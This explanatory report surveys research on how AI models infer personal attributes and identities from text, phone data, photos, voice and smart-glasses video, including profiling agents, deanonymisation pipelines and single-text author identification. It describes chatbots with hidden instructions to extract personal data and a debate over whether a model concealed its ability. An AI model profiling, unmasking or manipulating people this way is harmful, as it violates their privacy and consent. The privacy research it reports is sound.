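# What AI models can infer about individual people from passive observation

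## What passive observation is, and how an inference about a person is scored

Passive observation means learning about a person from data they produce anyway, without questioning them, acting on them or experimenting on them. Shopkeepers and detectives have always done it, and online advertisers have done it on a large scale for about thirty years. Advertisers worked mostly from structured records such as purchases, web addresses and GPS coordinates. A multimodal AI model, which takes in several kinds of data such as text, images, sound and video, can also work cheaply from an inbox, a photo album or a voice message. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models guess the age, location, job and other details of Reddit users from their comments, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

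People who work on AI risk have two worries about these inferences. The first is manipulation, which means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. A model that knows a person's circumstances might be better at this. The second is about oversight. The people who use, test and correct AI models also leave data behind, and a model could draw conclusions about them. How serious either worry is depends partly on how accurate the conclusions are. What counts as accurate varies with what the model is guessing and who supplies the right answer.

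Incidental data is data created for a purpose other than the conclusion someone draws from it. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that passed 465 volunteers' calendars, contacts, current location and a few photos to openly available language models, which then wrote five guesses about each volunteer. In one case, the model cited a calendar entry containing only a name and the word "Ultrasound" as a sign of a possible pregnancy. Whoever typed that entry presumably wanted to remember an appointment.

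### Disclosure, elicitation, experiment, recall

If the calendar's owner had told the app about a pregnancy, that would be disclosure rather than inference. The two are usually easy to tell apart. In an example from Staab and colleagues' paper, a Reddit user complained about a nasty intersection on their commute and the wait for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user was in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is a local peculiarity, although the user had disclosed only an annoying commute.

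In elicitation the observer asks, openly or by steering the conversation. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial of this with 502 people, each of whom chatted with one of twelve chatbots. Some of the chatbots were ordinary. The others had hidden instructions to ask for personal information, whether bluntly, after first giving some useful help, or wrapped in sympathy. More than 90% of the people who met an asking chatbot gave some away, against 24% of people who got a voluntary form. Asking has its own errors, though, because people notice and make things up. Among participants who admitted to faking, the researchers confirmed 40 cases against details that the recruitment platform already held, and 33 of those 40 people had met one of the two less subtle versions. A calendar entry answers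 nobody's question, so its author has no such reason to lie. (Systems that score personality from a guided conversation are elicitation too, however chatty they feel.)

An experimenter acts and then watches what happens. For example, a company sends half its customers a message about saving money and the other half a message about safety, then looks at who buys. It learns things about what motivates people that watching alone rarely shows.

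Recall needs no new data about the person. A model that gives a senator's birthplace is probably recalling it from training. Recall only covers what was in the training data, whereas inference works on any text given to the model. Recall also spoils tests of inference, because a model trained on somebody's Reddit account could appear to infer facts it had memorised. Staab and colleagues therefore checked their 520 profiles for memorised text and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

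### Two hard cases

A chatbot with a memory is a borderline case of passive observation. Someone might mention a divorce while asking for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot saves a note of it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved, taken from histories donated by 80 users. They found no request to remember anything for 96% of the notes.

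Most of the notes keep information the user disclosed after it has served its purpose. A language model acting as judge classified 77% of the notes as things the user had said outright or in other words. It classified another 14% as following logically from the conversation, and the remaining 9% as having weak support or none. In one of the weak cases, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user may have been making a playlist for a friend.

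The definition has to be applied to each conclusion separately, because a single product can involve disclosure, passive observation and elicitation. If a user names an illness and the assistant notes it, that is disclosure. If the assistant guesses that the user has money worries from several questions about cheap meals, that is passive observation. If it then asks about the user's rent to fill a gap in its notes, that is elicitation. The line between passive observation and elicitation is not sharp, since a chatbot's ordinary replies also shape what people say next. A workable test is whether the question serves the task the user came with.

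Users cannot easily check what an assistant has kept. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) posed as invented people in chats with five commercial assistants, using personal details odd enough that no model could have known them from training. The assistants stored details that came up only for an immediate task, and the memory that users can inspect showed, on average, around 20% less than the assistants had stored.

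Smart glasses can passively observe a bystander who may not have written, posted or uploaded anything. When the wearer asks the built-in assistant to describe the scene or translate what someone is saying, the camera or microphone switches on. *Smart glasses* (2026), a warning from the French data protection authority, CNIL, points out that people nearby may not realise this, because the glasses look like ordinary glasses and the warning light has a short range and does not come on for every use. The observation is passive because the device records what the bystander was doing anyway, and nobody questioned her or did anything to see how she would react. If the wearer provokes her for the camera, the observation is no longer passive.

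Getting consent from people in the background of a recording can be practically impossible, according to G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026), and companies may want to reuse the recordings for other purposes, such as improving AI models. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* describes a woman who did not know a stranger had filmed her until friends sent her the video in 2026, after it had gone viral.

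A device can observe someone without recording them. Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters* that Meta's glasses can analyse the surroundings through the camera without the recording light coming on. Identifying someone is a separate step from recording them, and software can do it. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), writing in *VICTORY* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recount that Meta removed face-recognition code from the glasses' companion app in June 2026, days after WIRED exposed it. The wearer is observed too. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities warn that raw data from motion sensors can reveal mood, physical health and driving habits.

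### What a model can guess at, and who knows the answer

Ground truth is the answer used to score an inference. It is easy to get for some targets and almost impossible to get for others.

| Target | Possible ground truth | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute: a checkable fact, such as age, job, home town or religion | Documents, or the person's own word | Facts go out of date, and people shade their answers |
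| Identity: which particular person this is | A confirmed name or account | People who want to stay anonymous will not confirm it |
| Trait: a lasting disposition, such as extraversion | A questionnaire, or ratings by friends | Friends and the person may disagree |
| State: a passing condition, such as anger or fatigue | The person's report at that moment | Memory blurs it quickly, and onlookers only know how the person looked |
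| Health | A diagnosis or laboratory test, with a questionnaire as a stand-in | People without a diagnosis may still be ill |
| Intention | What the person says they plan, or what they later do | Plans change, so a correct guess can look wrong |
| Vulnerability: a feature of a person or their situation that makes a given influence work on them or harm them more than it would others | Their response to that influence, compared with other people's | Nobody knows the answer until the influence has reached them |

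Studies differ considerably in who supplies the correct answers. Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, so their test measures how well a model agrees with careful human readers. It marks a model wrong for a correct inference if the readers misinterpreted the clue, and it leaves out facts that no reader could spot.

Radway and colleagues asked the phone's owner to rate each guess, which works better for facts but is still messy. One guess was that a volunteer had "a personal connection to a horse", based on photos of someone standing beside one, but the person in the photos was the volunteer's daughter. The researchers call such errors "accurate-adjacent", meaning that they are wrong about the owner but still useful to an advertiser. Vague guesses can also score well while revealing little about the individual. Many people would give a good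 rating to the guess that they are suburban homeowners with a moderate to high income and likely dependents, because that description is so common. In the ChatGPT study, the judge checked only whether the conversation supported a note, not whether the note was true.

The choice of questionnaire can decide whether a method appears to work. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) tested a ready-made voice model for depression on recordings of 136 pregnant women, who had also filled in two questionnaires. The model did noticeably better than chance when scored against a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, but no better than chance against the PHQ-8. The researchers had not planned this comparison and want to see it replicated. Their tentative explanation is that many PHQ-8 questions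 are about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy disrupts anyway, while the model seemed to respond to signs of distress such as crying.

### Precision, recall, AUC and correlation

Precision is the share of a model's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds, and has nothing to do with recalling training data. A model that names someone's home town only when they have mentioned the local football ground and two street names will have high precision and poor recall. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and add specificity, the share of people without the condition who test negative.

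Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but also causes more false alarms. AUC ("area under the curve") measures performance without a chosen cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The voice model's AUC was 0.510 against the PHQ-8 and 0.645 against the Edinburgh scale. Judged by the Edinburgh scale, it would score a woman who was a true case above one who was not about 13 times in 20.

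For things that come in degrees, such as extraversion, researchers usually report the correlation between two sets of scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the scores show no tendency to rise or fall together. Correlations tend to sound more impressive than they are. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve and their correlation is *r*, then for two random people, the one who scores higher on one measure also scores higher on the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. For *r* = 0.3 that is 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The two depression questionnaires correlated at 0.66 in Wiley and colleagues' main sample, which corresponds to about 73%. It would be unreasonable to expect much better agreement from a voice recording.

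These numbers mean little unless the system is tested on people who were not in its training data. Wiley and colleagues also trained their own model, using 375 acoustic measurements per recording from only 316 people. With more measurements than people, some combination will separate the depressed from the rest by luck, then fail on new people. Data leakage, where information about the test cases gets into training, can be harder to spot. If a woman submits two recordings and one is used for training and the other for testing, a model can score well by recognising her voice. The researchers excluded participants with duplicate sessions and selected the useful measurements from the training data alone. As a check, they shuffled the depression labels, and the procedure scored about 0.5, as expected from chance. Under these rules, their model reached an AUC of 0.494 on the outcome they had registered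 in advance. Looser rules inflate results, which is a recurring problem in depression research.

### A thousand people

The base rate is the share of a population that has a given characteristic, and it can matter more than the quality of the test. According to pooled studies that Wiley and colleagues cite, the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has about 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity when compared with a clinical interview. If 12% of 1,000 people have a condition, a screen with those rates flags 102 of the 120 who have it and 132 of the 880 who don't.

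| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 102 | 132 | 234 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 748 | 766 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 234 people the screen flags, 102 (44%) have the condition. The screen classifies 850 of the 1,000 people correctly, but a rule that declares everyone healthy would classify 880 correctly and miss everyone who has the condition. The same screen's flags would be right 71% of the time if 30% of people had the condition, and about 5% of the time if 1% had it.

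A high base rate can also make a useless test look good. Among the women in the study, 56% screened positive on the questionnaire, so the home-made voice model had a precision of 56% despite an AUC of 0.494. That looks better than 44%, but the researchers calculated that at a base rate of 12%, the model's precision would drop to 12%, the same as choosing people at random.

A doctor cannot justify treating a patient on the basis of a flag that is wrong more often than right. The flag can justify a proper interview, which is how clinics are supposed to use a screen, but it is of little use to a doctor who has no time for interviews. Because of the screen's mistakes, 132 of the thousand people may worry or take pills unnecessarily, and 18 go home with false reassurance.

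A screen with this many errors is still useful to somebody who sends messages to millions. About 44 in a hundred flagged people have the condition, compared with 12 in a hundred people chosen at random, so the sender needs an average of 2.3 messages to reach one of them instead of 8.3. The wasted messages cost next to nothing. Out of a million people, the screen flags 234,000, including 102,000 of the 120,000 who have the condition, and it doesn't matter to the sender which of the flagged people are mistakes. Advertisers already accept much lower accuracy. Radway and colleagues cite a finding by Neumann and colleagues that major data brokers guessed people's gender and age bracket correctly 24.4% of the time on average.

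## Facts of a life inferred from text, photos, sound and phone data

### How a remark becomes an attribute

To get from a hook turn to Melbourne, a language model needs only the remark and what it learned in training. Staab and colleagues placed a user's comments inside a fixed prompt that asked for three guesses at each attribute, likeliest first, with reasons. The prompt contained nothing about traffic rules. (The researchers invented the examples they printed, to protect real users, but kept them close to real comments.)

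Most remarks reveal little on their own, but weak clues add up. Suppose one commenter in a thousand lives in Melbourne, and people there mention hook turns a thousand times as often as people elsewhere. A remark about a hook turn then raises the odds that its author lives in Melbourne from 1 in 1,000 to roughly even. If the same person also mentions Australian football, and Melburnians do that ten times as often as others, the odds become 10 to 1, or about 91%. These figures are made up, and a model does not do this calculation explicitly, but they show why a long history of dull comments can be revealing. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the clues are independent. Melbourne has hook turns because of its trams, so a remark about trams would add less if the person had already mentioned hook turns.

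GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the facts that Staab and colleagues had labelled, and at least one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%, from only 40 cases). Some of the wrong income guesses were close, such as "low income" for someone with no income.

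These figures describe people who had revealed something about themselves. The researchers took comments from 381 forums where personal details were likely to come up. The 520 profiles had eight attributes each, making 4,160 facts to find, and the human labellers were reasonably sure of 1,066, about a quarter. They rated nearly three-quarters of their labels in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. GPT-4's accuracy on the facts they could not label is unknown.

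### Automated profilers

Staab and colleagues gave the model about eleven comments per user. Later systems fetch the material themselves and do not work from a fixed list of attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four copies of a language model with different instructions. The first plans the next step, and the second downloads the user's posts, ten at a time. The third extracts personal details, noting the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the fourth merges the details and removes contradictions.

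The researchers ran AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users who averaged 857 posts and comments each. It inferred about 86 attributes per user, more than 120 times faster than human profilers and at a fiftieth of the cost. It used one user's worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, as a clue to his height.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and judged all those with a confidence score of 4 or 5 to be correct. Those scores covered 98% of the attributes AutoProfiler found. This result may overstate its accuracy, because the users were pseudonymous and nobody asked them whether the attributes were true.

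It is also doubtful that four agents are better than one prompt. Du and colleagues argue that a model misses indirect details if it gets all the posts at once. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 208 real Reddit users who had shown their age and sex in the label beside their username. They removed comments that gave the answer outright and ran every method on the same model, GPT-4o. The single prompt scored 92.1% and AutoProfiler 57.0%.

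Much of that gap arose because AutoProfiler failed to finish on long histories, completing only 144 of the 208 users. On the 143 users that every method completed, the single prompt still led by 94.8% to 82.2%. The scoring was generous on age, since any range containing the true age counted as correct. The test also covered only two attributes, so it cannot show which method is better at finding unexpected ones, such as height. Still, the single prompt's results show that profiling someone takes little more than pasting their text into a chatbot.

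Narrower questions are harder for models to answer. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models guessed occupations from 50 tweets per user, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when the job categories were more specific.

### What 465 phones gave away

Phones hold notes that, unlike Reddit comments, their owners wrote only for themselves. Radway and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, tested what a model can infer from those notes. Their app, Priva-See, ran on the phones of 465 American adults recruited through the site Prolific, who each received $15.

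The app took up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favoured screenshots, the owner's favourites, photos in folders with names like "private" or "secret", and photos taken far from the owner's apparent home. The server kept only each contact's name, area code and organisation. It kept the organisation because people often use that field to note how they know someone ("John Smith, Tinder").

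Two openly available models from Meta then drafted guesses about topics such as health, politics and relationships. Llama 3.3 70B used the text, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B used the photos. A further step selected the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. The whole process took less than three minutes. The volunteers then rated each guess.

| Volunteer's rating | Share of guesses |
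|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

About half of the guesses were right and 30.9% were wrong. Location was the most common subject (24.7%), followed by money (17.4%) and relationships (11.3%). Medical conditions accounted for 8.5% and mental health for 2.6%.

The best guesses tended to be based on something the owner had written down. The model inferred from a calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" that the owner was taking ADHD medication, and from an entry about applying for nutrition benefits that the household might be short of money. Volunteers rated 59.3% of the guesses accurate when the model's reasoning mentioned the calendar or reminders.

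The model based other guesses on the neighbourhood. In one case it used local voting history as a base rate and concluded that the owner was probably a Democrat. Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the inaccuracies that volunteers described, and a typical cause was the model assuming that someone in a rich area was rich. The sample may have made this worse, because 28.7% of the volunteers earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans by the researchers' figures.

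It is less clear how far to trust the 48.8%, because volunteers can easily agree with a vague guess, and 23.9% of the guesses were about "you or someone close to you". If one person in twenty has a certain illness, a guess that a particular person has it will be right 5% of the time. A guess that it affects that person or at least one of nine friends and relatives will be right about 40% of the time, if the cases are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The study lacked a good control, such as showing some volunteers guesses written for a stranger and counting how many they accepted.

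The app also chose what to guess, so its score is a kind of precision, and the study did not measure recall. This also makes the researchers' comparison with the data brokers' 24.4% uneven. The brokers had to guess gender and age bracket, whereas Priva-See could guess whatever was easy to infer from the phone, and its volunteers could rate a guess "somewhat accurate".

The study may also understate what models can infer. Meta released both of the models it used in 2024, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. The researchers also limited computing time to about three minutes per person and looked at ten photos from albums that may hold thousands. They call their accuracy a lower bound. A better model could plausibly correct misread acronyms and muddled dates, but it still could not infer from a photo alone that the girl beside the horse was the owner's daughter.

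### Photos, voices and first-person video

Photos can reveal personal facts that text leaves out. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they add, using more than 500 fictional social media users. A language model generated twelve attributes for each user, wrote matching life events and posts, and described scenes for an image generator to draw. The study then tested how well six multimodal models could infer the attributes with and without the pictures, and two language models graded the answers from 0 to 100.

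The pictures raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9 and for age from 7.2 to 44.0. They helped little with income, where no model reached 6, and the score for hobbies fell from 70.2 to 61.6. The jump for sex is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score around 50, and a score of 18.5 suggests that the models often gave no usable answer from text alone. The pictures may also be tidier than a real album, because they were made to match a description.

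Twenty computer science students attempted the same task on some of the profiles and could use search engines and chatbots. Their average score was 37.1, compared with 54.3 for the best model, Google's Gemini, and they took more than twice as long. Both the students and Gemini got everyone's sex right, but the students did better on education and relationships.

Results are similar for recordings of real voices. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, collected 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, and took the speakers' details from biographies and public records. They asked 13 audio models about eight attributes. On average, the nine openly available models identified gender correctly 92.9% of the time, but age only 30.5%, accent 25.9% and education 14.5%. The four commercial models scored lower on most attributes, partly because they refused to answer more often.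 GPT-4o-Audio, for example, declined every question about weight.

Some individual models did much better, and one was right about income 61.2% of the time. These scores don't show that income can be inferred from a voice. When the researchers asked the same questions with empty recordings, the weaker models gave much the same mix of answers as they had with speech. One of these, MERaLION, had the second-best score on income, 51.7%, so a model can evidently score fairly well on this test by often giving an answer that happens to be common.

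First-person video, such as smart glasses record, rarely shows the wearer's face but does show their hands. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the wearer's gender, race and age group, using more than 9,000 real clips from two existing collections. It reports accuracies of 70–80% for models without special training. It also reports the score for always guessing the most common group, which considerably changes how those accuracies should be interpreted.

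| Attribute | Best model without special training | Always naming the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73.2% | 60.7% |
| Race | 65.4% | 54.2% |
| Age group | 79.6% | 79.5% |

The models could infer gender and race from the video to some extent, but almost nothing about age. The labels used as ground truth are also approximate, because crowd workers assigned them after watching footage of the camera wearers filmed from outside. The test therefore measures agreement with the workers' impressions of how a person looks. Video reveals more when software can match it to other footage of the same wearer, which is an identification problem.

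### Hiding the clues

People could protect themselves if they knew which remarks revealed personal facts. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 240 Americans could recognise such remarks. Each participant read four short texts from SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic online comments, and judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer. Each text revealed one attribute, which participants identified 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They noticed more than 60% of the clues to location and relationship status but only 21% of those to occupation. They also saw many clues that were not there.

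The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text to stop a model from inferring it. 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded half the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words, counting only the texts where it found something to change. It was not designed to stop indirect inference. ChatGPT still guessed that the author was married after "my wife" was changed to "a family member".

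Most people reworded the sentence but kept the clue. One taxi driver had written that people respected "me driving them around more". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model could still infer the occupation. Someone else replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which did hide the qualification. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deletion 63%, more general wording 67% and deliberate ambiguity 71%. The researchers deliberately picked about as many successes as failures, so these rates are too high, but the ranking is useful.

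Real life is harder than this survey in one respect, because nobody tells people beforehand which attribute is at risk. But the participants were working on invented comments by strangers, and they might have been more careful with their own secrets.

Software that removes names and places does not reliably prevent these inferences either. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, set to remove locations, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where the commenter had more or less stated the fact, because it deletes words like "Melbourne" but leaves indirect clues such as a mention of a hook turn. Across the attributes tested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the easiest clues and by only 8 for the hardest.

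A more promising approach is to find the few posts that reveal the most. Khan and colleagues built their profiler to cite the posts it relied on, and for the typical Reddit user it cited about 3% of them. From those posts alone, a model inferred the attribute correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. A person could feasibly delete or edit 3% of their history in an afternoon. But accuracy with the full history was 84.6%, so other posts may carry the same information, and the researchers warn that the citations are not a complete list of the evidence.

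An AI assistant can also leak facts about its user in the messages it writes for them. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by giving such a message to another model, which has to guess private facts about the sender without seeing the assistant's memories or the original task. Needing a lift does not count as private, but a medical reason for not driving presumably would.

*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that masks parts of smart-glasses video. Ten wearers marked what they wanted hidden in their own footage, and they disagreed. Some wanted the shipping labels on parcels covered, while others did not mind an unopened package. The system therefore records each wearer's choices, and it found 84% of the regions that wearers wanted masked. The study did not test what a model could infer from the rest of the picture, and the survey suggests that people are poor judges of that.

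Developers can also train or instruct their models to refuse to infer personal attributes. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that most models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate was 10.7%, from Google's. Wang, Lin and colleagues told six audio models not to infer personal attributes. Refusals rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender, the attribute that models infer best. Refusals offer little protection against someone who runs an open model and writes its instructions.

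### Consent to data and consent to conclusions

Most privacy laws depend on notice and consent, under which a company describes the data it collects and people agree or have a chance to object. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that this fails when a company can infer much more than it collects. His example is the American retailer Target, which, according to a 2012 *New York Times* article, identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The customers knew what Target had sold them but had no idea that their purchases revealed a pregnancy.

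Many laws also give special protection to "sensitive" data, such as information about health. Solove thinks AI makes this category almost impossible to define, because combinations of ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. If buying lotion can indicate pregnancy, legislators could treat shopping lists as health data, but the same reasoning would soon extend to nearly all data. If they ignore inferences instead, a company that would need special permission to ask a customer whether she is pregnant can infer it from her purchases.

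The Target story is an anecdote about a correct guess, and it doesn't show how many customers received baby advertisements by mistake. Solove's case is weaker for attributes such as income, which models often get wrong. But false conclusions can also harm people, and nobody consented to those either. The model wrongly judged one Priva-See volunteer to be well off, and the volunteer worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might make the same mistake.

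A possible reply to Solove is that companies could ask for consent to the conclusions as well as the data. There is some evidence that this would make a difference. After seeing what Priva-See had inferred, 52% of the volunteers said they would handle app permissions differently, though these were only stated intentions from people who had just taken part in a privacy study. Radway and colleagues suggest that when an app asks for access, the phone should explain what the app could infer. But a warning written today cannot list what next year's models will be able to infer.

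The owner of a phone also cannot consent for everyone whose information is on it. The volunteer who kept the calendar said the ultrasound entry was about a pregnant sister-in-law.

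## Recognising who someone is

Identifying a person means narrowing a set of candidates to one. Each answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates evenly halves their number, so 33 such answers are enough to single out anyone alive (2³³ is about 8.6 billion).

Most facts split people unevenly, and the rarer a fact is, the more it narrows down who someone could be. Suppose an anonymous commenter reveals that they live in a certain town of 8,000 people. If they also mention their birthday, about 22 candidates remain. If they then mention a job that one person in a thousand does, there is probably only one. In general, a fact that is true of one person in *n* gives as much information as log₂(*n*) yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates, so the town is worth about 20 questions, the birthday 8.5 and the job 10. The total is more than the 33 needed to single out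 one person among everyone alive, although facts that go together, like Melbourne's hook turns and trams, add up to less.

Ordinary records contain enough facts to recognise someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results that show this. Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex single out 87% of Americans. This is plausible because roughly 30,000 postcodes, 29,000 possible birth dates and two sexes make about 1.7 billion combinations, several for each American. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95% of the people in mobile phone records.

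To name someone who is unique in a dataset, an observer needs a second source that has some of the same facts next to a name. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed structured data. Identifying people from less structured material required a skilled investigator, and this requirement protected most people who posted under a pseudonym.

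Language models can work with the messy material, and they also do well on Netflix's tidy data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the Netflix problem to agents, which are language models that can search and take other steps on their own. In the version with the least data, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In other tests, agents linked people to their identities without being asked to.

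### Matching a comment history to a person

Lermen and colleagues built a matching system with four stages. In the first, "extract", a language model summarises whatever in someone's posts might help to identify them, which is a new use of attribute inference. In "search", software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and shortlists the candidates with the closest lists. In "reason", language models compare the shortlist with the person and either choose one candidate or decline to choose. In "calibrate", the system scores its confidence in each match, and whoever runs it sets a cut-off that trades recall against precision. Lermen and colleagues kept the code and data private to avoid helping stalkers.

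The main test was to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers had removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

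The reasoning stage matters most when mistakes have to be rare. Search alone can find people who resemble the target, but it is bad at separating true matches from coincidental resemblances.

The comparison with the Netflix method is somewhat unfair, because that method was designed for film ratings and here had to work from a list of 332 professional attributes. The researchers therefore also tried to match people's comments in Reddit's largest film forum to their comments in smaller ones. This was much harder. At 99% precision, the new system found 2.8% of people and the Netflix method found none. The new system did much better with people who had discussed more films. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

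A larger pool of candidates makes a person only somewhat harder to identify. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. The counting argument explains why, since singling out one account in a pool 89 times as large takes only six or seven more yes-or-no answers.

Everyone in these tests had a match to find, which a real investigator cannot assume. Lermen and colleagues used Reddit histories split into an earlier and a later part to estimate that, if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That estimate is fragile because it relies on a sample of 5,000 people without a match. One false alarm among them at the same cut-off would have reduced the precision to about 4%.

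The researchers also tried a simpler approach. They gave an agent with web search a description of each of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to identify the person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave up on 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These users were unusually easy to find. The researchers knew the right answers only because all 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and people who do that have little reason to be careful about what else they post. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for people who want to hide, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same. Precision would still fall. If the agent recognised only 25 out of 338 careful users and misnamed another 25, half of its answers would be wrong.

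There is some evidence that models can identify people even when a company has tried to protect their identities. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews that an AI tool had conducted with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used widely available models with web search to link six out of 24 of the scientists' interviews to specific scientific works. This revealed the works' authors, but only in some cases which of them had given the interview.

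Lermen and colleagues then tested their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It gave names for 11, and the researchers judged by hand that nine were right, though they say nobody can fully verify this. Scientists are also relatively easy to identify, because their publications describe the same projects under their real names.

The researchers think the main change is that identifying someone now takes less time and money. The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but they do in minutes what could take a person hours. Someone with a grudge can now spend a few dollars on an attempt that used to be worthwhile only for important targets. The researchers doubt that AI companies can prevent this, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

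### Recognising an author from one text

Some models can identify a writer from a piece of text without searching. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words from an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which named her as the writer. It also recognised her from a school progress report, a piece of a fantasy novel and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little, although for one of them it guessed two other members of the same chat group. Piper suspects that friends pick up each other's writing habits.

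Anecdotes like this are hard to interpret. *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same result with two new paragraphs about a martial art, but also that the success rate fell from about 90% to 15% overnight. Several readers could not reproduce the result at all. One suggested that a thousand people might try this every week and only the ten who succeed would write about it. Its follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never guessed correctly. Commenters disagreed about whether the model had lost the ability or learned to hide it.

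Later in 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested this properly in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. One set of texts was 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference and had access to the reviews and the reviewers' identities.

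Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49% and GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test with openly available weights, did so 5% of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable the public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

Machine-learning researchers are easier to recognise because they publish a lot. Fable also recognised Reddit users more often when they had posted more. It gave the right username for 31% of new Reddit comments overall. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. Accuracy also varied by forum, with 79% on one about the programming language C++ and 13% on one about anthropology.

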